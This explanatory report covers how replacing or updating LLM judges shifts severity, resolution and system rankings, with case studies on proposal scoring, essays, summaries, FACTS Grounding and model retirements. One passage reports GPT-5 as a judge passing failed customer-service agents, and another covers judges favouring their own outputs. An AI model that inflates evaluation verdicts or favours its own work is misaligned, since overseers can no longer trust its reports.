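Broken software did not cause this, since all 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked contained a readable score, and the rationales were specific to each proposal, with little wording in common. The updated judge could also still find flaws. Asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed an average of 8.75 for flawed proposals and 8.0 for clean ones, whereas Mistral 3.1 had listed more for the clean proposals (12.5) than for the flawed ones (11.7). The update had therefore damaged the last step, in which the judge turns its assessment into a number, represented in the model by the slope of g.

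Changing the temperature didn't help. About 90% of the anchor proposals still got the same score at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered that share to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. At temperature 0.6, the paraphrase raised the scores' standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still below Mistral 3.1's 0.94 with the original prompt. The same paraphrase made little difference to Mistral 3.1.

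At temperature 0, the updated judge with the paraphrased prompt separated clean from flawed proposals better than Mistral 3.1 had with either prompt (a gap of 1.64, compared with 0.73 and 1.17). The comparison covers only 24 proposals, and Mistral 3.1 ran at a different temperature. Still, rewording the prompt may restore an updated judge's ability to distinguish better texts from worse ones. It doesn't make the new scores more comparable with the old ones, because both the model and the prompt have then changed.

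### Do the two versions just know different things?

A newer model may have seen a published version of the proposal in training, or may understand a method that the older model didn't. Qwen 3.6 recognized 29% of the proposals well enough to give a verifiable title, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If the scores differ because of this knowledge, giving both models the same information should bring the scores closer together.

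Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of about six facts from each proposal, extracted by a different model. The average difference between versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, and the 95% interval (−0.04 to 0.16) includes zero. Irrelevant background facts, such as a definition of reinforcement learning, reduced the difference by 0.17 SD for Qwen and 0.11 SD for Gemma. Adding a list to the prompt seems to have mattered more than what the list contained.

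The facts were not very useful for judging soundness, however. They covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found, as measured by automatic word matching. The researchers also tried short lists of defects, which covered 29%. An exploratory analysis of Qwen and Gemma suggested that these lists reduced the difference by 0.21 SD more than lists from other proposals did. A preregistered repeat with Mistral found no such effect, but its interval ran from −0.49 to 0.33 SD, too wide to rule out an effect of the same size. Information chosen by an expert might work better, but nobody has tested it.

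Zhang and Yang also attached a list of another proposal's defects to a clean proposal. Qwen 3.5 lowered the clean proposal's score by 0.95 points on average and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30, so the updated judge was less swayed by confident but irrelevant criticism.

The old and new versions of a judge also seem to respond to different things in the same text, whereas the model assumes that they assess each criterion identically. Another language model compared the two versions' rationales for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. The rationales had the same substance for 46% of these proposals with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. In the other cases, the new version usually cited different defects. No human checked these comparisons, so the percentages are rough.

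### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

Zhang and Yang also compared two dated GPT versions, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April, using the same prompt. They had to use OpenAI's default sampling settings because these models did not accept a temperature, and they couldn't inspect or freeze the weights, so they treat the results as descriptive.

GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, lowering the average score on the anchor set from 5.96 to 5.25, or by 0.45 SD (95% interval 0.32 to 0.57). On the 220 proposals of the wider pool, it was 0.73 SD stricter (0.64 to 0.82), so the anchor-set estimate of the change was too small, whereas with Gemma it had been too large. GPT-5.5 still separated clean from flawed proposals well, with a gap of 3.11 compared with GPT-5.4's 3.52.

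Much of the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was a uniform shift in scores, but the order of the texts changed too. On the wider pool, the Kendall correlation was 0.66 between the two versions and 0.82 between two runs of GPT-5.5. Turnover in the top 30% was 27% between versions and 18% between runs, so about a third of the turnover between versions came from the update.

With a fixed pass mark of 6, the two versions gave different pass/fail results for proposals in 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% on the anchor set.

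### Five updates on student essays

Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese practice essays, scored from 0 to 1000, also compared judge versions. The table shows how the average changed and how well the old and new versions each agreed with the human scores. Weighted kappa penalizes large differences most and also falls if a judge is consistently too harsh or lenient.

| Update | Change in average | Pearson correlation with humans | Weighted kappa with humans |
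|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, even the 19-point change for Opus. The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so the effect of one update doesn't predict the effect of the next, even within the same product line. The Llama comparison is the least like a routine update because it spans two model generations.

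Sunkavalli preregistered the hypothesis that updates would change severity but not agreement with people. The hypothesis failed because weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. Most of that change probably comes from severity. Kappa rose between Nova Lite and its successor, as scores went from 148 points below the human average to 23 below. It fell for Sonnet, which went from 56 points below to 189 below. It stayed at 0.38 for Llama, which went from 30 points above to 40 below, about the same distance from the human average. But the correlation stayed the same or rose by up to 0.03, even for Sonnet 4.6.

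The updates changed some essays' scores more than others. After averaging three runs per version, the changes in individual essays' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the update. If run-to-run noise was typical of Sunkavalli's judges, it would account for only about 35 points. That leaves a spread of roughly 30 to 100 points around the average change, which is larger than the 19-point average change for Opus.

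Judges' severity can also depend on how good the text is. Sunkavalli tested this on the English essays, using one of the two human ratings to sort them by quality and the other to measure the judges' severity. Using separate ratings avoids mistaking a rater's error for an effect of quality. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. If an old and a new judge differ in how their severity changes with quality, the change in their average scores will depend on which essays a team uses.

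### The same judges with a reworded rubric

Sunkavalli also tested whether the harshest judges stay the harshest when the prompt changes. Eleven judges scored 250 Portuguese and 350 English essays, using one independently written paraphrase of the original rubric for each language. The Kendall correlation between the judges' order of severity under the old and new wording was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges switched order in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

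In English, rewording the prompt can make the stricter of two judges the more lenient one. English itself may not be the reason, because the languages also had different essays, rubrics and scales. Still, a comparison of two judge versions under one prompt may not hold under another. Similarly, Mistral 3.2's loss of resolution partly disappeared with a paraphrased prompt.

Whether an update makes a judge harsher or more lenient can also depend on the texts. Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on the four English sets, where its scores averaged 18.4% of the scale below the human ratings, compared with 21.7% for Sonnet 4.5. The Nova and Llama updates each had the same effect in both languages, with Nova becoming more lenient and Llama stricter.

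### Are newer judges stricter?

Neither study supports this, although Zhang and Yang describe it as a common planning assumption. Besides the updates above, they compared DeepSeek V4 Flash with the more capable V4 Pro and found Pro 0.42 SD more lenient. Counting that pair, the newer or stronger judge was more lenient in five of the two studies' ten comparisons (Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Sonnet 4 to 4.5, and Nova) and stricter in the other five (Gemma, GPT-5.4 to 5.5, Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, Opus, and Llama). Gemma's direction is uncertain, and ten comparisons are too few to estimate how often updates make a judge more lenient or stricter, but they are enough to reject a general rule.

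GPT-5 was stricter than an older judge in one study and more lenient in another. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, it scored finance papers lower than GPT-4o did on correctness, but its overall scores were the same on average. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, its pass rate was up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. It often counted handing the customer over to a human as a success, on the grounds that the agent had tried everything it could. This reasoning was sometimes right, but it also led GPT-5 to pass agents that had failed.

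Zhang and Yang suggest that whether an update raises or lowers the average score depends on the old judge's mistakes. Qwen 3.5 had scored clean proposals too low, so correcting this raised the average, while Gemma 3 had scored flawed ones too high, so correcting that lowered it. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and covers two cases. To predict a shift this way, a team would need human ratings that show where its current judge goes wrong, and would have to assume that the update fixes those errors.

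A newer judge is not reliably more accurate either. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on three sets of pairwise verdicts and one set of pointwise labels. Accuracy on the pairwise sets never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine tests showed a significant difference.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) found larger changes in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, where models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the share of grades on one dataset that exactly matched the human ones fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a simple prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that used a rubric of questions. With the simple prompt, the correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, so the update may have changed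 the level of the grades more than their order.

Yu and colleagues also used a language model to classify the errors that newer Gemini Flash versions made where an older one had been right. With the rubric prompt, the most common error was rejecting slightly relevant passages (33%), but the newer versions also often gave too much credit for a passing mention (14%). So one update can make a judge too strict about some texts and too lenient about others. In another 18% of cases, the model's written reasoning was sound but its final score contradicted it, which resembles what happened to Mistral 3.2.

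### What carries over to summaries

The size and direction of these changes don't carry over from proposals to code, as Zhang and Yang's second test shows. They had the three open-weight pairs review 48 short pieces of Python code, half with a planted bug. Mistral 3.2 was again more lenient than 3.1, by 0.79 SD, but it did not lose its resolution. Its most common score covered only 31% of the results, and it separated clean from faulty code almost as well as its predecessor. Qwen's update, which clearly raised the scores of proposals, had no detectable effect on the average score for code. A judge can check the factual consistency of a summary, a third kind of text, against a source article, but it can't check the soundness of a proposal that way.

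The distinction between the three kinds of change applies here too, and tests on summaries include examples of each. When GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT on SummEval, coherence scores rose but the ranking of systems changed little, while consistency scores became less fine-grained. When Li switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newer judge was also slightly more lenient.

A more recent GPT comparison had the opposite result. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to score the same Chinese summaries of long illustrated documents, written by about two dozen systems. Each score was the average of three runs on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave much lower scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's overall average was 4.52 with GPT-4o and 3.58 with GPT-5.

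The two judges ranked the systems similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.894, but scores dropped by very different amounts with GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-14B both averaged 4.36 with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, they averaged 2.46 and 3.11. No formula based only on the old score could give both new scores, because it would have to convert 4.36 into two different numbers.

GPT-5 also spread the scores out more. Excluding one very weak system, the open-weight baseline models averaged between 3.90 and 4.46 with GPT-4o as judge and between 2.24 and 3.31 with GPT-5. The range nearly doubled, so an update can increase resolution as well as reduce it.

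None of these three comparisons on summaries reports how much the old judge's scores changed between runs. Without that baseline, Qwen's update would have seemed to disrupt the ranking of proposals almost as much as Gemma's, because turnover was 37% for Qwen and 39% for Gemma.

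## Can a change of judge reverse which system looks better?

Yes, a change of judge can make the weaker of two summarization systems look better. This happens most easily when a team compares one system's score from the old judge with the other system's score from the new judge, because a difference in how strictly the judges score then looks like a difference in quality. Scoring both systems with the same judge removes that error, but the old and new judges may still disagree about which system is better.

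### How severity gets into the comparison

Suppose the old judge scored system A in January and the new judge scored system B in June. Let old(A) be the average score that the old judge gives A's summaries, and new(B) the average that the new judge gives B's. The team sees the difference new(B) − old(A). Adding and subtracting old(B), the score that the old judge would have given B, splits this difference into two parts:

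new(B) − old(A) = [old(B) − old(A)] + [new(B) − old(B)]

The first bracket is the fair comparison, since one judge scores both systems. The second is how much system B's score changes when the judge changes. It involves only B, so it has nothing to do with which system is better.

In an invented case, A gets 0.70 from the old judge on a scale from 0 to 1, and B gets 0.74 from the new judge. The new judge is 0.048 more lenient, which is how much the average overall score rose when Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The old judge would therefore have given B about 0.74 − 0.048 = 0.692, slightly less than A:

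0.04 = −0.008 + 0.048

The whole gain comes from the new judge. An ordinary significance test would not reveal that one judge is more lenient than the other, because it checks only whether the gain could come from which summaries the team happened to score. With 500 summaries per system and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2²/500 + 0.2²/500), or about 0.013. The apparent gain of 0.04 is more than three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 comparisons.

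Scoring more summaries makes the mistaken conclusion look more certain. Going from 500 to 2,000 summaries per system halves the standard error, but the judge is still 0.048 more lenient. The corrected difference of −0.008 is smaller than one standard error with 500 summaries, so these scores give no reason to prefer either system.

The correction is also uncertain, because 0.048 is the average change for other summaries, and the change for B's summaries may differ. If the new judge raised B's scores by only 0.03, the old judge would have given B 0.71, and B would still be 0.01 ahead. Scoring both systems' summaries with the same judge makes the correction unnecessary.

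### When one judge is not enough

If the old judge is no longer available but the team has kept A's summaries, it can score them with the new judge. The same difference then splits in another way:

new(B) − old(A) = [new(B) − new(A)] + [new(A) − old(A)]

The fair comparison now uses the new judge. It gives the same result as the old judge's comparison if the new judge shifts both systems' averages by the same amount. In the invented case, A leads by 0.008 with the old judge. If the new judge adds 0.048 to both averages, A still leads by 0.008. But if it adds 0.048 to B's average and 0.030 to A's, B leads by 0.740 to 0.730.

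Changing the judge reverses the ranking when it raises the trailing system's score, relative to the leading system's, by more than the original gap between them. A new judge that orders individual summaries differently can reverse the ranking only if the gains and losses fall unevenly on the two systems, for example because it deducts more for a flaw found mostly in one system's summaries.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) includes a test of this with two judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both scored the same 226 answers with the same rubric. The answers fell into eight groups according to how the researchers had run the model that wrote them, and some groups came from compressed or sped-up versions of that model.

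The two judges' overall averages were almost identical, at 6.09 for Claude and 6.11 for Gemini. For single groups, Gemini's average was between 0.10 lower and 0.20 higher than Claude's. This was enough to reverse 2 of the 28 possible pairings:

| Pairing | Claude's averages | Gemini's averages |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative version (λ = 1.0) and reference sample 2 | 6.67 and 6.64 | 6.57 and 6.60 |
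| Speculative version (λ = 0.2) and reference sample 1 | 6.40 and 6.30 | 6.30 and 6.37 |

Every pairing with a gap of more than 0.10 kept its order when the judge changed. The two reversals are weak evidence that the judges disagree, because each group had only 25 to 31 answers. Even the two reference samples differed by 0.34 with Claude as judge, so gaps of 0.03 and 0.10 were too small to establish a ranking.

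Other changes of judge have shifted systems' scores much less evenly. In the test on Chinese summaries, two systems tied when GPT-4o was the judge but were 0.65 points apart when GPT-5 was. A change that large in the gap between two systems could reverse a lead of more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Do judges favour their own summaries?

If judges give higher scores to text written by their own model, that would be one source of unequal shifts. In a comparison of a GPT system with a Claude system, replacing a GPT judge with a Claude judge would then help the Claude system and hurt the GPT system.

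*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this on news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized 1,000 articles from each of the CNN/DailyMail and XSUM datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with the other models' and with human-written ones, without being told who wrote them. It saw each pair in both orders, and its confidence in its own summary was averaged across the two.

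Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of which summary was better, but they could still check whether the judges contradicted each other. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, while GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. If the two judges agreed about quality, these shares would add up to 100%. For each pair of models, they found a total above 100%. In the hypothetical example, switching the judge from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would cut GPT-3.5's share of wins from 60% to 30%.

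The effect was less consistent when the judges rated summaries one at a time from 1 to 5. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed signs of favouring their own summaries, while Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from every source. Llama 2's pairwise verdicts were also hardly informative, since 89% of them reversed when the two summaries swapped places, compared with 25% of GPT-4's.

The researchers suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and when the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries grew too. False author labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the XSUM summaries labelled as theirs, but made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail.

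Part of this has a simpler explanation. A model that writes a poor summary of a difficult article may also judge summaries of that article badly, and so pick the wrong one whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own summary was worse than a competing one and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. Then they replaced the judge's summary with another model's summary that had also lost to the competing one. A judge that favours itself should choose its own bad summary more often than the other model's.

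On news summaries, the opposite happened:

| Dataset and judge | Cases | Chose its own worse summary | Chose another model's worse summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 | 114 | 46.8% | 69.0% |
| XSUM, GPT-4 | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% |
| XSUM, GPT-3.5 | 173 | 50.0% | 69.8% |

These results remove most of the evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favour their own news summaries because they wrote them, but they don't show that the two judges are biased against their own summaries. GPT-5 decided which summary was worse, and choosing the "worse" one 70% of the time means the judges disagreed with GPT-5 more often than random guessing would. The other models' summaries may also have lost by smaller margins than the judge's own did.

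Across all the experiments, the control accounted for about 90% of the measured effect, but some self-preference remained on other tasks. Gemma 2 9B still chose its own worse answers to general instructions 23 percentage points more often than other models' worse answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the difference was 19 points on multiple-choice questions.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own English and Chinese summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. A judge that is lenient to every system would also score its own summaries higher, so this comparison is informative only alongside the judge's scores for other systems.

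A preference that every judge shares won't reverse a ranking when the judge changes. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), nine small judge models tended to prefer machine-written summaries to human-written ones, especially when the two had few words in common. They did so even when another small model had written the machine-written one. Switching between such judges would still leave human summaries at a disadvantage.

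Self-recognition, shared style and plain error can all make a judge favor some systems over others, so the cause matters little to a team that changes its judge. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the effect can be. On this leaderboard, run by Google and the data-science site Kaggle, three judges checked whether a given document fully supported each model's response. The scores are the percentages of responses that passed on 860 public and 859 private tasks.

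| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public | GPT-4o, public | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private | GPT-4o, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 70.7 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 86.5 |

On the private tasks, the Claude judge scored Claude 4.2 points higher than GPT-4o, while the GPT-4o judge scored GPT-4o 7.1 points higher than Claude. A leaderboard that used only one of these judges would have reversed the ranking by switching to the other. Judges favouring their own model can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini judge also scored GPT-4o higher on the private tasks, and the GPT-4o judge scored Claude higher on the public ones.

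Part of the private gap comes from another step, in which the organizers counted a response as a failure if all three judges agreed that it didn't properly answer the request. Before they applied this rule, GPT-4o's lead with its own judge was 2.1 points, within the margin of error. Across all the models, Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. They averaged the three judges' scores to limit this bias, which left Claude and GPT-4o almost tied at 79.4 and 78.8.

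### Do pairwise verdicts avoid the problem?

Pairwise verdicts cancel out a change in the judge's severity only if the change affects both summaries equally. If the new judge is more tolerant of one system's typical flaw than the old one was, its verdicts will shift toward that system. Pairwise results from different months are also no more comparable than scores if the judge changed in between. If A beat a standard competitor 60% of the time with the old judge and B beat it 64% of the time with the new one, the four-point difference could come from the systems, the judges, or both.

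Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't explain why an outcome changed after a change of judge. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or do badly on different texts, or the code may have parsed its replies differently. Their finding that successive MiniMax releases had almost the same accuracy therefore doesn't mean those releases would pick the same winner.

Two judges that agree with people equally often can still pick different winners. In an invented example, systems A and B summarise the same 100 articles, and people prefer A's summary for 50 and B's for the other 50. The old judge agrees with people on 85 articles, and its 15 mistakes all favour A, so A wins 65 to 35. The new judge also agrees with people on 85, but its 15 mistakes all favour B, so B wins 65 to 35. The two judges give different verdicts on 30 articles.

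The significance test that Yang and colleagues used can't rule out such a reversal. It considers only the pairs that exactly one of the two releases judged correctly, and compares how often each release was right. If an update corrects 40 wrong verdicts and makes 40 correct ones wrong, the test finds no difference even though 80 verdicts changed. Yang and colleagues report accuracies rather than win rates for competing systems, so their results don't show how often a MiniMax update would have reversed a winner.

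LLM judges show biases that could affect one system more than another. On LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which matters if a team always shows the same system first. Showing every pair in both orders removes most of this problem.

Length is harder to balance, because one system may write longer summaries. The researchers added the same harmless padding to answers and measured how much it swayed each judge. Their bias measure was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. If system B is wordier than A, B could lose many of its wins when a MiniMax judge replaces the Qwen3 one.

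No judge was the most accurate on every dataset. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on the general-purpose set PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of votes from the website Chatbot Arena. A judge chosen for its accuracy on one kind of text may therefore be less accurate than another judge on the texts that a team needs to compare.

### FACTS Grounding replaced its judges

FACTS Grounding is a good real-world example because the organizers changed the judges but kept the tasks. Each task has a document and a request, and about 42% of the requests ask for some kind of summary. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

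*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, released in December 2025, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The organizers also modified the scoring prompt slightly. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), calls the new version "an extended benchmark" and gives no old scores for comparison.

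Before the change, Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 responses, of which human raters had found 252 fully supported and 68 not fully supported. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Judge | Prompt | Passed | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 95.9% | 10 | 3 |
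| GPT-4o | Old | 84.7% | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 77.2% | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | Old | 88.4% | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | New | 64.1% | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 76.6% | 33 | 42 |

On average, the old panel passed 86% of the responses, the new panel 70%, and people 79%. The new panel catches far more unsupported responses, but its average is about 8 points below the human one, which is no closer than the old panel's, at about 7 points above. The organizers chose judges by macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies both supported and unsupported responses, not whether its pass rate is right.

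The new prompt seems to have caused nearly all of the drop. It lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 88% to 64%. The paper lists two different results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old prompt, which imply pass rates of 82% and 95%. Whichever is right, the new models would have passed an average of at least 85% of the responses with the old prompt, which is about the same as the old panel's rate or higher. So an edit that the organizers describe as slight changed the average more than replacing all the judge models did.

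The leaderboard scores fell as well. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists scores that Kaggle had published before the change, and five of those models also appear in the new table:

| Model | Old judges | New judges | Change | Failure rate, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 74.2 | −13.6 | 12.2% to 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 69.9 | −15.4 | 14.7% to 30.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1 | 56.1 | −23.0 | 20.9% to 43.9% |
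| o3 | 69.9 | 36.2 | −33.7 | 30.1% to 63.8% |
| o4-mini | 62.1 | 29.3 | −32.8 | 37.9% to 70.7% |

The five models kept their order, although some lost more than twice as many points as others. This happened because every model's failure rate roughly doubled, as the last column shows. Doubling lowers a weak model's score by more points than a strong model's, but it can't change their order.

The organizers don't say whether the new judges scored these five models' old responses or new ones. If the responses were new, part of each change may come from different model versions or settings. The test on 320 fixed responses suggests that this part is small, because the failure rate there also roughly doubled, from 14% to 30%.

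Favouritism by judges towards their own developer's models doesn't explain the pattern. The new panel has no Claude judge, and Claude 4 Sonnet did lose more points than the Gemini models. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lost the most, even though one of the two new judges, GPT-5, is also from OpenAI.

Mixing the two sets of scores would produce badly wrong comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash's new score and o3's old score are both 69.9, yet Flash leads by 15.4 points with the old judges and by 33.7 with the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 69.0 with the new judges, would seem slightly worse than o3 with its old score. The second version of the formula separates the two effects:

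69.0 − 69.9 = [69.0 − 36.2] + [36.2 − 69.9] = 32.8 − 33.7 = −0.9

With the new judges, Gemini 3 Pro's real lead over o3 is almost 33 points (the first bracket), but the stricter judging hides all of it.

This mistake is easy to make because the old scores are still published. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 87.8% and gives no version number. Compared with that score, Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0 looks like a drop of 18.8 points in one generation. When the new judges score both models, the drop is 5.2 points.

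None of the nine models in the original 2024 paper is among the 15 in the new one, so the published scores for GPT-4o (78.8 in 2024) and GPT-5 (69.6 in 2025) can't be compared fairly. If GPT-4o's failure rate also doubled, its new score would be about 58, well below GPT-5's, but this estimate is extrapolated from five other models.

### Changing the competitor or the formula too

Some leaderboards compare every system with the same baseline system and report how often each system beats it. *AlpacaEval*, which ranks models by how well they follow instructions, changed both its judge and its baseline in version 2.0. The baseline is now GPT-4 Turbo, and tatsu-lab's *alpaca-eval* package also recommends a GPT-4 Turbo judge by default.

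Win rates from version 1 and version 2 can differ because one system is better, the judge changed or the baseline changed. For example, a system that beats a weak baseline 80% of the time could be worse than one that beats a strong baseline 40% of the time. The developers kept the old version available through a setting, so a team can run both versions on the same answers as long as the provider still offers the old judge model.

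Win rates against the same baseline are comparable only if the judge is also the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset contains GPT-4 judgments of 72 models, each compared with the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. A new model could be ranked among them only if the same GPT-4 judge compared it with that snapshot.

According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) of Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena rankings, its leaderboard for AI agents used to apply simple rules to decide whether an agent had made a mistake when it ran a command. The rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden inside longer commands. On October 12, 2026, Arena replaced the rules with an LLM judge, changed the formula that turns failures into a score, and renamed the score from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability". The new name makes it less likely that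 someone will compare old and new scores by accident, though it doesn't make them comparable.

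## Does naming a fixed model version keep the scores comparable?

Naming a fixed version prevents the provider from replacing the judge model without users noticing, but only until the provider withdraws that version. Other parts of the judge, including the software that runs the model, can still change.

### Aliases, snapshots and downloaded weights

A provider can point an alias such as "gpt-4o" to a different model at any time. A snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a dated version with its own name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page, snapshots let users "lock in a specific version of the model". Downloading a model's weights, which are its parameters, gives a stronger guarantee, because no provider can replace or withdraw a copy stored on the team's own computers.

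Some aliases switch to newer models much less often than others. On the GPT-4o page, the alias points to the August 2024 snapshot even though a November 2024 snapshot was available. OpenAI's *Changelog* has six entries for "chat-latest" between May 5 and November 24, 2026, so a team that used this name for monthly scores may have had six different judges. OpenAI also calls "chat-latest" a snapshot while warning that the underlying model will change regularly, so a model labeled a snapshot is not necessarily fixed.

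For the newest models there may be no dated name to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single snapshot, "gpt-6-astra".

### How "gpt-4" changed in 2023

Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, measured what happened to their scores when a model alias changed. People read a story and retold it from memory, and GPT-4 decided which of the story's clauses each retelling contained. To check GPT-4's scoring, three of the researchers scored 30 retellings of a 44-clause story by hand. GPT-4 scored the same retellings through the alias "gpt-4" on May 23 and July 3, 2023, and through the June snapshot, gpt-4-0613.

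For each clause, the researchers calculated the share of retellings that contained it. The table shows how closely these shares correlated.

| | Human average | gpt-4, May 23 | gpt-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4, May 23 | 0.89 | | |
| gpt-4-0613 | 0.937 | 0.94 | |
| gpt-4, July 3 | 0.944 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists "gpt-4" as another name for gpt-4-0613. The July alias scores and the snapshot scores therefore probably came from the same model, and their correlation of 0.99 shows roughly how much two runs differ. The May scores correlated less with both, which suggests that the alias switched models between May and July. The switch brought the scores closer to the human ones, but a study that used the alias from May to July would have been scored by two different models.

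Even a correlation of 0.99 can't rule out a shift in the average. If the July judge had credited each clause in an additional 5% of the retellings, the correlations in the table would stay the same, but the average person would seem to remember 2.2 more of the 44 clauses. Anyone comparing volunteers tested in May with volunteers tested in July could then mistake the effect of the new judge for better memory. Georgiou and colleagues report only correlations for the GPT-4 versions, but they did find such a shift between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which credited nearly every clause more often.

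### How long a snapshot lasts

OpenAI has retired or will soon retire many of the GPT models that published studies used as judges. The dates below come from its older and newer retirement lists.

| Judge model | Used by | Shutdown | Time since snapshot date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | Shen and colleagues | September 13, 2024 | 18 months |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Chiang and Lee | September 13, 2024 | 15 months |
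| GPT-4, March 2023 | Shen and colleagues | March 26, 2026 | 36 months |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Georgiou and colleagues, Stureborg and colleagues | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | FACTS Grounding, *MMLDSum-LLM* | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | Yagubyan, Norman and colleagues | January 14, 2027 | 30 months |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Norman and colleagues | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |

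Researchers can no longer rerun Shen and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard service. The FACTS Grounding organizers, who adopted GPT-5 as a judge in December 2025, will lose access to that model a year later unless they make a special arrangement. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a retired model, but most research groups probably can't afford it.

The warning can also be shorter than a team expects. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, with exceptions for safety or compliance. It announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, three months before the shutdown date, and the list includes no reason for the shorter notice.

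Teams that follow the provider's advice on a replacement model can still end up with different judges if they switch at different times. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

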